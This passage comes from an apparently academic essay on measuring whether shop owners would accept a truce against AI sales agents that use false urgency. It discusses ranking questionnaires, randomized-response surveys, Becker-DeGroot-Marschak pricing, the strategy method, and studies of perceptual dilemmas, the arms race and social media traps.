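| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

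The prediction roughly holds. Raising T from 600 to 800 reduced matching by about nine percentage points on average in both groups. More than 70% of participants in each group changed their strategy at least once across the eight games. If those changes reflect what people wanted, the same person can have an assurance preference at one level of temptation and a dilemma preference at another. A shopkeeper who would forgo an extra $10 a week may not forgo an extra $1,000. A researcher therefore has to measure the shopkeeper's preference at the stakes the shopkeeper faces.

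Selfish people who make occasional errors could produce a similar table, because they would cooperate by mistake more often when the mistake costs them less. Baader and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two explanations. Ninety-seven Nottingham students each decided, in 64 games, whether to return a partner's cooperation. Twelve always took the larger sum for themselves and six always cooperated. The researchers could estimate a usable weight on the partner's earnings, equivalent to β, for 70 of the students. The average weight was 0.41, and 64 of the 70 had a weight significantly above zero. A model of self-interest with errors matched 80% of these students' choices, and adding the weight raised this to 89%. Both models were fitted to the same choices they were tested on, so either would probably do worse on new ones.

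The results also cast doubt on the assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Among the first movers in the second experiment, who could only end up level or behind, the average α was about 0.11. When Miettinen and colleagues fitted separate weights to each combination of first move and responses, dropping the assumption raised the share of students whose choices inequality aversion could explain from 60% to 79%. A lower α favours restraint because it lowers the belief threshold. In the two-shop dilemma, a shopkeeper with a β of 0.41 has a threshold of about 70% if her α is 0.11, but 80% if her α is also 0.41.

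### When the principal is a firm

The participants in these experiments played for their own money. A manager who gives up a sale out of fairness to a competitor gives up the owners' money, and she may feel she has no right to. Competition can also make her fairness irrelevant. Fehr and Schmidt concluded that the economic environment determines whether fair or selfish types dominate the outcome, and the blender market is an example. A β of 0.41 would be enough to make a seller hold back against one or two rivals who also hold back, but not against three, let alone nine.

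A manager's pay can make her act as if she cared about rank even when she doesn't. Suppose a shop has the assurance numbers and one rival, and its manager's bonus depends on its profit plus half its lead. That sum is 8.5 if she alone is aggressive and 8 if both shops are restrained, so she will want the aggressive agent, although the owners would earn 6 with it and 8 without it. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite Aggarwal and Samwick's observation that contracts based on a firm's own and its rivals' performance create a prisoner's dilemma among firms that compete on quantity. They also cite a model by Kyle and Wang in which, under some conditions, two investment funds both hire overconfident managers and both expect lower profits as a result. Hiring such a manager is much like sending an aggressive agent. A researcher who interviews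 a firm should therefore ask how it pays the person answering, and whether the owners would give the same answer.

Firms are also seldom equal, which can make a truce less attractive to the weaker ones. In Schneider and Shields's experiment, mutual cooperation paid one player $4 and the other either $4 or $6. The player who would get $4 cooperated significantly more often when the partner would get $4 too, as inequality aversion predicts. Similarly, a small shop that would earn 8 under a truce while its rival earned 12 would value the truce at 8 − 4α, where α is the strength of its aversion to earning less than its rival.

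### When an agent stands in between

People may care less about a rival's loss when they deal with the rival's agent instead of the rival. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play prisoner's dilemmas with either another person or an artificial agent acting on a person's behalf. Cooperation did not differ between the two in games played once, but in repeated games people were less likely to cooperate with the agent. Participants who said they expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an agent than a human. Fear of being exploited can't explain that, since they expected their partner to cooperate.

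The reason may be that they thought an agent was less likely to retaliate in later rounds. If they had cared less about the person behind the agent, the difference should have appeared in the single games as well. A shopkeeper with the same belief would see a larger long-run gain from lone aggression, and she might change her mind once a rival's agent had answered her false countdown with its own.

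Other experiments find that people exploit machines, though not in every case. Deroy (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, reports weaker cooperation with AI than with humans across nine experiments. LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* reports that participants were as willing to take a risk on an AI as on a human, but betrayed the AI's trust much more often for more money. A later study that Deroy co-wrote found that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated the two alike. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found high cooperation among 126 people playing repeatedly with GPT-5.2, at first comparable to cooperation between humans.

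The agent's behavior also seems to matter. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,152 participants and agents with three personas. People cooperated as much with fair agents, which put their own interest slightly first, as they do with humans, but less with agents designed simply to be helpful. Rivals may therefore be less tempted to exploit a restrained agent that still looks after its principal than one that gives way.

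In all these experiments, people made their own choices and the machine was their partner. A shopkeeper who sends an agent also puts some distance between herself and the shopper it deceives. If her dislike of lying is worth 2.5 when she talks to the shopper herself but only 1.5 when her agent does, delegating turns her assurance preference into a dilemma preference, although nobody's earnings change. Delegation can also have the opposite effect, as the title of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) indicates. A researcher who wants to know what a shopkeeper prefers in a market of agents should therefore ask her about agents, not about how she would treat the shop next door in person.

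## Asking principals to rank the possible outcomes

The easiest way to find out which preference a shopkeeper has is to describe the four outcomes and ask her to rank them. Her ranking can reflect everything an earnings table leaves out, such as a dislike of lying or the pleasure of finishing ahead. It also helps to ask how she expects her rivals to rank the same outcomes, because an owner who would gladly hold back won't do so if she thinks the others want to gain an advantage.

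### A question for the blender market

For the ten shops, the questionnaire could read like this:

> You and nine other shops sell the same blender, and each shop has an AI agent that chats with shoppers and settles the price. A restrained agent can cut the price, praise the blender and turn down offers, but it never says anything false about stock, demand or deadlines. An aggressive agent can do all of that, and it also makes false claims about stock, demand and deadlines when they help close a sale. Suppose you know for certain which kind of agent every shop has, nobody can switch for three months, and shoppers are as likely to notice a false claim as they are today. The four possible situations are (1) your agent is aggressive and the other nine are restrained, (2) all ten agents are restrained, (3) all ten agents are aggressive, and (4) your agent is restrained and the other nine are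 aggressive. How would you rank them, from the one you would most want for your shop to the one you would least want? Ties are allowed. If the other nine owners each answered for their own shop, how many do you think would put situation 1 above situation 2, and how many would put situation 4 above situation 3?

The four situations are T, R, P and S. An owner who ranks them in that order has a dilemma preference. An owner with an assurance preference ranks R first and P above S, with T anywhere after R. The ranking also identifies owners who put P above R and so want no truce at all. A pair of conditional questions would miss these owners.

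The researcher should shuffle the situations for each respondent, because anyone who leaves the list in the order printed here is recorded as having a dilemma preference. Shuffling removes that error but leaves a smaller one in the other direction. Of the 24 possible orders without ties, three count as assurance and one as dilemma, so people who answer at random will look like assurance types three times as often as dilemma types. Asking for the two key comparisons again later in the questionnaire should catch many of these respondents.

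Small changes in wording can distort the rankings more than careless respondents do. If the questionnaire doesn't define "restrained", an owner may picture an agent that agrees to every request for a discount. She might then value ten restrained agents at 5 instead of 8. If her other values are the assurance numbers, with T at 6, her order becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, and the researcher wrongly classifies her as having dilemma preferences.

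Doubt about the rivals has the same effect. Suppose an owner with the assurance numbers reads that the other nine shops "have promised" to use restrained agents, and she thinks there is an even chance that they are all lying. An aggressive agent is then worth 5 to her on average (half of 6 plus half of 4), and a restrained one 4.5 (half of 8 plus half of 1). She chooses aggression out of fear, which the question was meant to rule out. The wording above therefore makes the rivals' conduct certain, and a follow-up question should check whether she accepted it: "When you compared situations 1 and 2, how many of the other nine did you imagine were really restrained?"

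A third mistake is to ask what shops *should* do. Most owners will say that all ten should be honest. An owner with a dilemma preference can say so sincerely, because she would rather all ten show restraint than all ten be aggressive. Her answer doesn't show what she would pick for her own shop once the other nine had stopped.

### The Senate and the arms race

The best-known use of this design concerned the nuclear arms race. During the Cold War, game theorists often modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, with arming in the place of aggression. The model assumes that each side ranks the outcomes in a particular order, and few people had checked whether this was true. The political scientist Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, complained that the literature on cooperation between states took preferences as given and did not explore how often prisoner's dilemmas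 occur or how preferences form and change.

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for Soviet political elites, and also reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians. The data suggested that each side liked mutual disarmament best but thought the other side would most like to be the only one armed.

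| | First choice of the United States | First choice of the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| In American eyes | Both disarm | Only the Soviet Union is armed |
| In Soviet eyes | Only the United States is armed | Both disarm |
| If each side described itself correctly | Both disarm | Both disarm |

Plous called this a "perceptual dilemma". The two players have different payoff matrices in mind, neither of which is the true one, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they share one matrix and the payoffs themselves create the dilemma. A survey that asked only for the respondents' own rankings would have found that both sides wanted to disarm, which would not have explained the arms race.

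### How much suspicion it takes

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a model that shows why the second question matters. Each of two players is either "normal", with an assurance preference, or "bad", always choosing the hostile action, much as a player with a dilemma preference would. Neither knows the other's type.

Suppose an owner with an assurance preference faces a single rival, with the blender numbers. Let μ be the probability she assigns to her rival having a dilemma preference, and assume, optimistically, that a rival with an assurance preference would certainly hold back. Restraint is then worth 8(1 − μ) + μ = 8 − 7μ to her, and aggression is worth 6(1 − μ) + 4μ = 6 − 2μ, so restraint is better only if μ is below 0.4. Two owners who both rank mutual restraint first will therefore both send aggressive agents if each thinks the probability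 that the other has a dilemma preference is above 0.4.

One suspicious owner is enough to produce this result. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob has a dilemma preference, while Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann has one. Bob will be aggressive. If Ann knows what Bob thinks of her, she can predict this and will be aggressive too, even though she thinks he very probably has an assurance preference. So a thorough survey needs a third question, about what the owner thinks her rivals believe about *her*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the adversary has observed or how much it currently trusts you.

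The researcher can also use the threshold to check whether a set of answers is plausible. If owners judge one another accurately, suspicion alone makes them all aggressive only where more than 40% of them have a dilemma preference. In such a market, fewer than 36% of randomly matched pairs (0.6 × 0.6) would consist of two owners with assurance preferences. Suppose every agent in a market is aggressive, yet 90% of owners give the assurance ranking. The owners may badly misjudge one another, as Plous thought the superpowers did. They may trust one another's motives but not expect anyone else to move first, since universal aggression is also an equilibrium among owners with assurance preferences. Or many of them may not be telling the truth.

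The political scientist Andrew Kydd similarly concluded from a one-shot model that conflicts between two sides that both want only security are probably a small proportion of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold when the players meet repeatedly. If one player mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one and the other never learns of the mistake, the resulting conflict can last a long time, and such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as mistakes become very rare. Shops that watch each other's agents for months are closer to the repeated case.

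### Did the two sides really misjudge each other?

A less charitable reading of Plous's data is that respondents all wanted their own side to be the only one armed but didn't want to say so. They would then rank mutual disarmament first for themselves and attribute the wish for superiority to the enemy, which would produce the same pattern. The stand-ins for the Soviet elite add to the doubt, because they could only report what they thought Soviet leaders wanted.

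Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups were less inclined to believe that the superpowers misunderstood each other. They more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma, and they often regarded both superpowers as aggressive. As outsiders, they had less reason to flatter either superpower than it had to flatter itself, though they may have picked up the same suspicions from the same newspapers.

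Laboratory evidence suggests that people don't generally think the worst of others. Among the Zurich students whom Miettinen and colleagues studied, those with the assurance pattern were too trusting, while those who always defected when moving second underestimated their partners. The students seem to have assumed that others were rather like themselves, which is roughly the opposite of a perceptual dilemma. But they were anonymous students at one university, with no history of hostility between them. Competing shops probably fall somewhere between these students and parties with decades of hostility behind them.

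To settle the matter in a given market, a researcher can put the same questions to both sides and compare each side's guesses with the other's answers. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison using seven paired surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. Across 24 questions, the elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was. This shows that people can be wrong for twenty years about preferences that matter to their work, though it doesn't show that competitors misjudge each other, because the public is not the elites' rival.

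In the blender market, all ten owners answer for themselves and guess about the other nine, so the guesses can be compared with the owners' own answers without another survey. If they guess on average that seven of their nine rivals would rank situation 1 above situation 2, but only three of the ten owners do, the market looks like a perceptual dilemma. Asking "how many of the nine?" is better than asking about "your rivals" as a group, because an owner may think that two of them are crooks and the rest are decent. Politicians also misjudge their constituents' opinions less, by about half in one respect, when they draw the whole spread of opinion instead of naming one figure.

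In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested the idea in the laboratory by giving some subjects a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. When the opponent only matched their moves, subjects in both games stayed competitive in their choices, attitudes and emotions. When the opponent began with a run of unconditional cooperation before matching, subjects in the perceptual dilemma became significantly more cooperative than those in the prisoner's dilemma. Plous had assigned the preferences, so the experiment can't confirm that senators told the truth. It does suggest that owners who only match one another may never discover that they all want the same thing, and that they could learn this from a survey that reports their rankings.

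### Answers that cost nothing

An owner who ranks situation 2 first gives up nothing by saying so. Economists who compare hypothetical with real payments usually find that people name a higher price when they won't have to pay it, though the gap varies a good deal between studies. A ranking is safer in this respect than a stated price, because it can change only if the hypothetical setting inflates some values more than others. If an owner exaggerates all four values by half, 10, 8, 4 and 1 become 15, 12, 6 and 1.5, and the order stays the same.

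An owner's wish to look decent can distort her ranking, because it raises her stated values only for the outcomes in which her own agent is honest. Suppose this wish adds 2.5 to her stated values for R and S. The dilemma numbers become T = 10, R = 10.5, P = 4 and S = 3.5, and she now appears to have an assurance preference. If it adds 4, she claims that she would stay honest whatever her rivals did, and so does an owner whose true preference is assurance. A small bias therefore inflates the count of assurance preferences, while a large one produces an implausible number of owners who claim they would always be honest. If half the owners in a cut-throat market put situation 4 above situation 3, a researcher has reason to distrust the other half's rankings as well.

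A shopkeeper who only pretends to dislike lying can give the same ranking as one who really does, so a ranking cannot tell them apart. The answer has to have consequences, such as a price she must pay or a choice that the researcher carries out. If that isn't possible, the researcher can at least state how much is at stake. Preferences can change with the size of the temptation, as they seemed to in Baader and colleagues' games, and an owner who isn't given a figure may be imagining one too small to tempt her.

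Anonymity makes an embarrassing answer easier to admit, and a coin toss can make that anonymity nearly complete. Each owner tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes". If it lands tails, she answers truthfully whether she would keep using false urgency after all nine rivals had stopped. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from the owner's real answer, but the researcher can still estimate the share of owners who would keep the tactic. Suppose 70% say yes. About 50 points of that come from the coin, and the other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of owners would keep the tactic. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answered honestly. With 400 owners, the margin of error is about nine points either way, compared with five for the direct question. The method also gives only a share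 for the whole market, so it can't show what one particular firm wants.

Market researchers often ask instead what a *typical* owner would do, on the theory that people reveal their own wishes when they describe someone else. This is a problem here because the survey already asks about rivals to learn what the owner fears. If she says that seven of the nine would keep lying, she may be afraid of them, or she may be describing herself. A small prize for the guess closest to the rivals' actual answers gives her a reason to treat the question as a forecast. It won't remove the ambiguity entirely, since people use themselves as a guide to others.

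### Firms with a stake in the results

A firm that expects a regulator to read the survey may also choose its answers to influence regulation. If it wants to be left alone, it can claim that it would be honest whatever its rivals did and that no rule is necessary. If it wants a weak rule that it can quietly break, it would naturally give the assurance ranking, which implies that a promise from everybody would be enough. If it wants strict enforcement against its competitors, it can exaggerate how many of them are after the advantage.

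The disarmament talks of the mid-1950s suggest that stated positions can be a poor guide to preferences. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that both preferred mutual disarmament to an arms race, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. It wasn't an assurance problem either, since both games require the players to prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race. The case also weakens the part of Plous's evidence that came from political declarations, although the talks took place in an earlier period.

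Some precautions are easy to take. A university or a trade statistician can run the survey instead of the regulator, publish only totals, and do it before a rule is proposed. It also helps to question the head of sales and the head of compliance separately, because a firm that has agreed on what to tell regulators may not have agreed on what it wants. A firm's internal instructions to staff, if it will share them, are better evidence than any of its answers.

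Timing also matters when owners answer honestly, because their preferences may change. Jervis cites an argument, which he credits to the psychologist Daryl Bem, that people often form their preferences from their own behaviour. An owner who began using false countdowns in self-defence may, after a year, have come to regard them as part of good salesmanship. If the researcher surveys her only then, he may get an accurate answer but learn little about why she started. Surveying owners when they first set up their agents, and again some months later, would show whether their preferences had changed.

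### What surveys of agent users ask

Surveys of people who use AI agents have so far mostly asked how much they want to hand over, not how they rank the possible outcomes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. It used 45 scenarios across nine areas of life, including travel, household management, mental health and personal finance, and each respondent received one scenario from each area. For each scenario, respondents stated how much of the task they wanted to automate, how far they trusted an agent compared with a human worker or a mixed team, whether the AI should lead, what worried them about privacy, whether they thought the agent would serve their interests or its provider's, and what they would pay.

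People who trusted the agent more, or expected it to save them money, wanted to automate more. In their own words, many preferred to let the agent do most of the work while they kept some oversight or the final decision. None of these measures depends on what other people's agents do. A respondent who insists on approving every message has not said whether she would approve a false one, or whether her answer would change if she knew her competitor had already approved one.

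The same is true of the larger audit by Shao and colleagues that Wheeler and colleagues describe. It covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations and found that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Anthropic's Project Deal interviews came closer to distinguishing the two preferences, but Claude asked each participant for a single bargaining style to use with everyone. Someone who answered "negotiate hard" could have expected hard bargainers or hoped to meet soft ones.

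The conditional question would fit easily into such surveys if the scenario includes a rival, as renting a flat does and booking a flight effectively does not. A version for tenants could describe ten applicants for the same flat, each with an agent that writes to the landlord, and define an aggressive agent as one that invents a competing offer to hurry the landlord. Respondents would rank the four situations and guess how many of the other nine applicants would want to be the only one whose agent bluffs. Because Wheeler and colleagues had each respondent judge nine scenarios, the same design could also show whether people who would hold back in one kind of contest would do so in another.

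## Pricing an aggressive agent under different conditions

An owner can lose money by misstating her price, but not by misstating how she ranks outcomes. If she pretends that she would gladly give up false urgency and asks for no payment, she may get none. Economists ask for the price and use a random number to decide whether the trade goes ahead. A price also shows how strong a preference is, whereas a ranking of T above R is the same whether the gain is $10 or $1,000.

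### How a random price rewards an honest answer

Suppose each unit in the blender numbers is worth $100 over three months. All nine rivals use false urgency, so an aggressive agent is worth $300 more to the owner than a restrained one (P − S). The researcher doesn't know this figure and wants to find it out. The usual method is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which takes its name from the three researchers who proposed it in 1964:

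1. The owner names the smallest payment for which she would restrain her agent for three months.
2. A computer draws an offer at random between $0 and $600.
3. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, the researcher pays her the full offer and restrains her agent.
4. If the offer is lower, she gets nothing and her agent stays aggressive.

Her figure determines whether she trades, but not how much she receives. If she names $450, hoping for a better deal, she misses an offer of $400 that would have left her $100 better off. If she names $150, she has to accept an offer of $200 for something worth $300 to her. Averaged over all possible offers, naming $300 gains her $75, while naming either $150 or $450 gains her $56.25.

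Small errors cost her very little, however. Naming $330 loses her 75 cents on average, and researchers often carry out the trade for just a few respondents. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), respondents said what they would accept to leave Instagram for a month, but only 1 in 200 had a chance to earn any money. At those odds, even a $150 error would cost the owner about nine cents, so the method gives her a reason not to lie but little reason to think hard about her answer.

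Most people seem to understand the procedure. In *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, 86% of participants bid optimally for a voucher whose value they knew, and a researcher could give shop owners the same test before asking about their agents. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* discusses the finding that people's stated prices depend on the range of random prices, so the researcher should use the same range in every condition. Otherwise an owner's price might change between conditions even though her preference doesn't.

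### Three prices for a social media account

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) used this method to price the social media accounts of American college students. Its main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, plus 272 users of map apps for comparison. The students considered leaving the app for four weeks under three conditions. For each condition, they answered yes or no to a series of offers, which narrowed their price to a $20 range.

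| Average payment a user required | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave while other students stayed | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| To leave when other students had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| To have all participating students leave together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share of users who preferred that everyone leave | 60% | 46% | 26% |

A negative figure means users would pay. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody did. By their measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were in this trap. The Instagram average is less clear-cut, since the median user would have needed about $10 to accept a collective exit.

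The students had to believe the collective options were real, or their answers would have been hypothetical. The researchers recruited through College Pulse, which has a panel of 650,000 students. They said they would carry out one of the two collective options at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students, and that they expected 90% to comply. For the joint exit, one randomly chosen student would decide for everyone. The others would receive just enough money to make up for leaving, so the chosen student did not need to worry about harming them. If the chosen student went back to the app, the exit would end for everyone.

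Students in the Instagram group put the chance of reaching the two-thirds threshold at 45% on average. This was much too optimistic, since the panel included about 7% of undergraduates at the universities in the sample and no university reached the threshold. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception".

### From accounts to agents

For the blender shops, permission to use false urgency corresponds to the account, and the other nine shops correspond to the other students.

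| Question for the owner | What it estimates | Dilemma | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your nine rivals are aggressive. What is the least you would accept to restrain your agent? | P − S | $300 | $300 |
| Your nine rivals are restrained. What is the least you would accept to restrain your agent? | T − R | $200 | −$200 |
| All ten agents are aggressive. What is the most you would pay to restrain all ten? | R − P | $400 | $400 |

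Only the price of aggression among restrained rivals distinguishes the two preferences. The other two prices are the same for owners with either preference. A product market trap doesn't distinguish them either, because it requires P > S and R > P, and both preferences meet those conditions. The price of restraint for all does identify owners who don't want a truce, because an owner with P > R would have to be paid to accept one.

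That last price needs careful interpretation if a shop's agent is already restrained, because its owner compares a truce with S, not P, and would pay $700 whichever preference they have. Similarly, in the social media study, students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average for the others to leave, far more than the users would. The researcher should therefore record what each agent is doing before asking about a truce.

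The averages in the social media study are enough to fill in a payoff table. If R is set to zero, T is the price of the account after others have been asked to leave, P is the price of a collective exit, and S is P minus the price of the account while others stay.

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 39 | 0 | −24 | −79 |
| Instagram | 37 | 0 | −6 | −53 |
| Maps | 41 | 0 | 17 | −32 |

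On average, TikTok and Instagram were both dilemmas for their users, while map users did not want a collective exit. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest that the trap may be a prisoner's dilemma, which students could not escape just by coordinating on lower use. But once others had been asked to leave, 28% of TikTok users and 31% of Instagram users required no payment to do the same, so at most those shares can have had an assurance preference.

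The estimate of T − R was also the most affected by measurement error. For TikTok, raising the starting offer by $20 raised the final price by about $9, although the starting offer should have made no difference. The researchers could correct for this among 240 users, which raised the share who required no payment from 9% to 24%. In a study of shops, an error of that size could make many assurance preferences look like dilemma preferences.

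Another difficulty is that T − R can be negative, and the procedure can't record a negative price for leaving on one's own. A student who would pay to be off TikTok can stop using it for free. Likewise, an owner who prefers restraint when her rivals are restrained can restrain her agent for free, so she asks for nothing. The researcher learns that T − R isn't positive, but not whether it is −$1 or −$200. If an owner's true price is near zero, careless answers can only raise the recorded price, which again makes dilemma preferences look too common.

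The remedy is to ask these owners instead what payment they would need to let their agents use false urgency while rivals hold back. An owner with the assurance numbers would ask for $200. This question doesn't work well for social media, because a student could take money for keeping an account and then stay off the app, but a researcher can check an agent's conversations. The shoppers should be simulated, since otherwise the study would be paying shops to deceive real people.

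Researchers can also compare an owner's prices with the earnings from a simulated market. If being the only owner with an aggressive agent would earn her an extra $200, but she would accept $50 to forgo it, she may be willing to give up the other $150 to avoid lying. She may also be underestimating what lying earns, unless she saw the earnings before she named her price.

### Does an aggressive agent work like a social network?

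The TikTok price fell from $55 to $39 when others left, but the payoff table suggests that this wasn't because having an account became worse. Others' departure raised the value of having an account by $63 (from −$24 to $39) and the value of being without one by $79 (from −$79 to $0), so the price fell by the difference, $16. This weakens the obvious objection to the comparison, which is that a social network is less useful when other people leave, while a false countdown may work better when nobody else uses one.

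The same comparison works for agents:

(T − R) − (P − S) = (T − P) − (R − S)

When rivals become restrained, the price of aggression rises if their restraint helps an aggressive shop more than a restrained one. With the dilemma numbers, it helps an aggressive shop by 6 and a restrained one by 7, so the price falls from $300 to $200. Suppose instead that shoppers have learned to ignore countdowns because every shop has one, and would believe them again if only one shop did. If that raises T from 10 to 12, the price rises from $300 to $400 when rivals hold back. The social media results can't show which of these will happen in a market of agents, but they do show why the researcher has to ask about restrained rivals directly instead of inferring the answer from prices in a market where everyone is aggressive.

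Parents deciding whether to buy AI tools for their teenagers offer a closer comparison. In the main experiment of *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI plan worth $60 if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use, and by more than 60% between the lowest and highest levels. Extending this trend to zero use gives a price of roughly $14, so the average parent would still have wanted the plan if no other teenager used AI. This points to a positive T − R, but a study aid is useful even without competitors, and using one is not aggressive conduct.

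Some parents also read about an experiment in which unrestricted AI use lowered students' later test scores. This had almost no effect on what they would pay, but 57% preferred a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. The question about a ban involved no money, so we can't put a price on R − P here. Still, the result suggests that warning shop owners about the long-run damage from false urgency could increase support for a truce without changing what any of them would do on their own.

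### Making universal restraint believable

If an owner doubts that a promised truce among all the owners will take place, her answer is less likely to matter, but an honest answer is still best. If she doubts that her rivals would keep to the truce, her price changes, just as her ranking can. With a 45% chance that all nine rivals hold back and a 55% chance that all nine cheat, an owner with an assurance preference would ask for 0.45 × (−$200) + 0.55 × $300 = $75, which would make her appear to want the advantage.

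Doubt about whether the large exit would happen may have affected the Instagram answers. Students who thought it relatively unlikely needed $4 on average to accept it, while those who thought it more likely would have paid $19. Bursztyn and colleagues take this to mean that the trap would have looked worse if students had found the exit more credible. Another possibility is that students who wanted the exit persuaded themselves that it would happen.

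A laboratory market largely avoids this problem because the researcher can run all ten agents. Owners state their prices for each condition, the computer picks one condition, and the software gives every agent the corresponding instructions. The researcher can let owners inspect the rival agents' instructions and a sample of their conversations, and should remove or block any agent that makes false claims despite its instructions. Owners then have to trust the researcher instead of one another.

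In a study of real shops, a pending decision by somebody else can supply the condition. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young American TikTok users in early January 2025, days before a law was due to ban the app. They asked how much money each person would accept to leave Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat if the ban took effect, and how much if it didn't. Respondents put the chance of a ban at 46%, so either answer could easily have counted, and the researchers didn't have to promise to remove everyone from TikTok themselves. On balance, people valued Snapchat more if everyone lost TikTok, but not if they alone gave it up.

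An online marketplace considering a ban on false countdowns would offer a similar opportunity. The researcher could collect owners' prices for both outcomes before the marketplace decides, then carry out the trades that apply to its decision. Owners would also need to believe that the marketplace would enforce a ban.

The study of parents used a simpler rule, under which only the answer for the scenario closest to actual AI use would count. This works well when every scenario is plausible, but it is risky for the blender shops. If most agents in real markets are aggressive, the closest scenario will never be the one with nine restrained rivals, so the answer that distinguishes assurance preferences from dilemma preferences will never have consequences.

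A small group can also make a real agreement. More than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates joined a challenge that limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks, and they uploaded screenshots as proof. The data came from Nomo, a company that Bursztyn founded. The participants were only about 11% of the university's undergraduates, whereas an agreement covering all ten shops would need only ten signatures. The researcher could also check the shops' agent logs every day. But the shops with the most to hide might refuse to open their logs. Similarly, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the pricing study when it required their account names.

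## Paying for conditional choices with the strategy method

A shop owner may struggle to put a price on false urgency, but she can probably say which agent she would use if her rival held back, and which if it didn't. With the strategy method, researchers ask for both choices and pay her according to the one that turns out to apply. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the method in 1967. According to *A Theory of Experiments* (Chen and Schonger, 2020), his participants played a complicated game several times, discussed it in groups and got individual advice before they wrote down their strategies. Researchers now mostly use much simpler games and leave out the practice and the advice.

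### One first move and two replies

Suppose that only two shops sell the blender, and that simulated shoppers stand in for real ones. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Each owner chooses a restrained or an aggressive agent as first mover, without knowing what her rival will do.
2. She also chooses an agent as second mover, once for a restrained rival and once for an aggressive one.
3. The researcher pairs the owners at random, and a die decides which of the two moves first.
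4. The first mover's choice takes effect, followed by the second mover's reply to that choice. Both owners receive what their agents earn.

If the die makes Bob the first mover and he chose restraint, Ann's reply to restraint affects earnings, but her reply to aggression does not.

This is why the replies don't depend on what Ann believes about Bob. Let p be the probability she gives to his restraint. Her expected value is p × (R or T) + (1 − p) × (S or P), where her reply to restraint determines whether the first value is R or T, and her reply to aggression determines whether the second is S or P. Whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, she does best to answer restraint with restraint if R is above T, and with aggression if T is above R. Her reply to restraint therefore shows the sign of T − R.

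Her first move doesn't show this, because an owner who would exploit a restrained rival may still open with restraint, as some of the Zurich students did. If every rival answers aggression with aggression, then under the dilemma payoffs, opening with restraint earns more than opening with aggression when more than 43% of rivals would return the restraint.

| Reply to restraint | Reply to aggression | T − R | P − S | What the owner wants |
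|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Aggression | Negative | Positive | To match her rival (assurance preference if R > P) |
| Aggression | Aggression | Positive | Positive | Always aggression (dilemma preference if R > P) |
| Restraint | Restraint | Negative | Negative | Always restraint |
| Aggression | Restraint | Positive | Negative | The opposite of her rival |

Neither reply shows whether an owner prefers mutual restraint (R) to mutual aggression (P), so the researcher needs one more paid choice to identify owners who don't. He asks each owner whether she would make both agents restrained or both aggressive, and sometimes carries out one owner's answer for the pair.

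With ten shops, each owner can state a reply for every number of restrained rivals from zero to nine. Nine owners' first moves then determine which of the tenth owner's replies applies. Her schedule of replies shows how many rivals must show restraint before she restrains her own agent, if any number is enough. Economists often collect such schedules in public goods games, where members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared fund.

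### How common each pattern is

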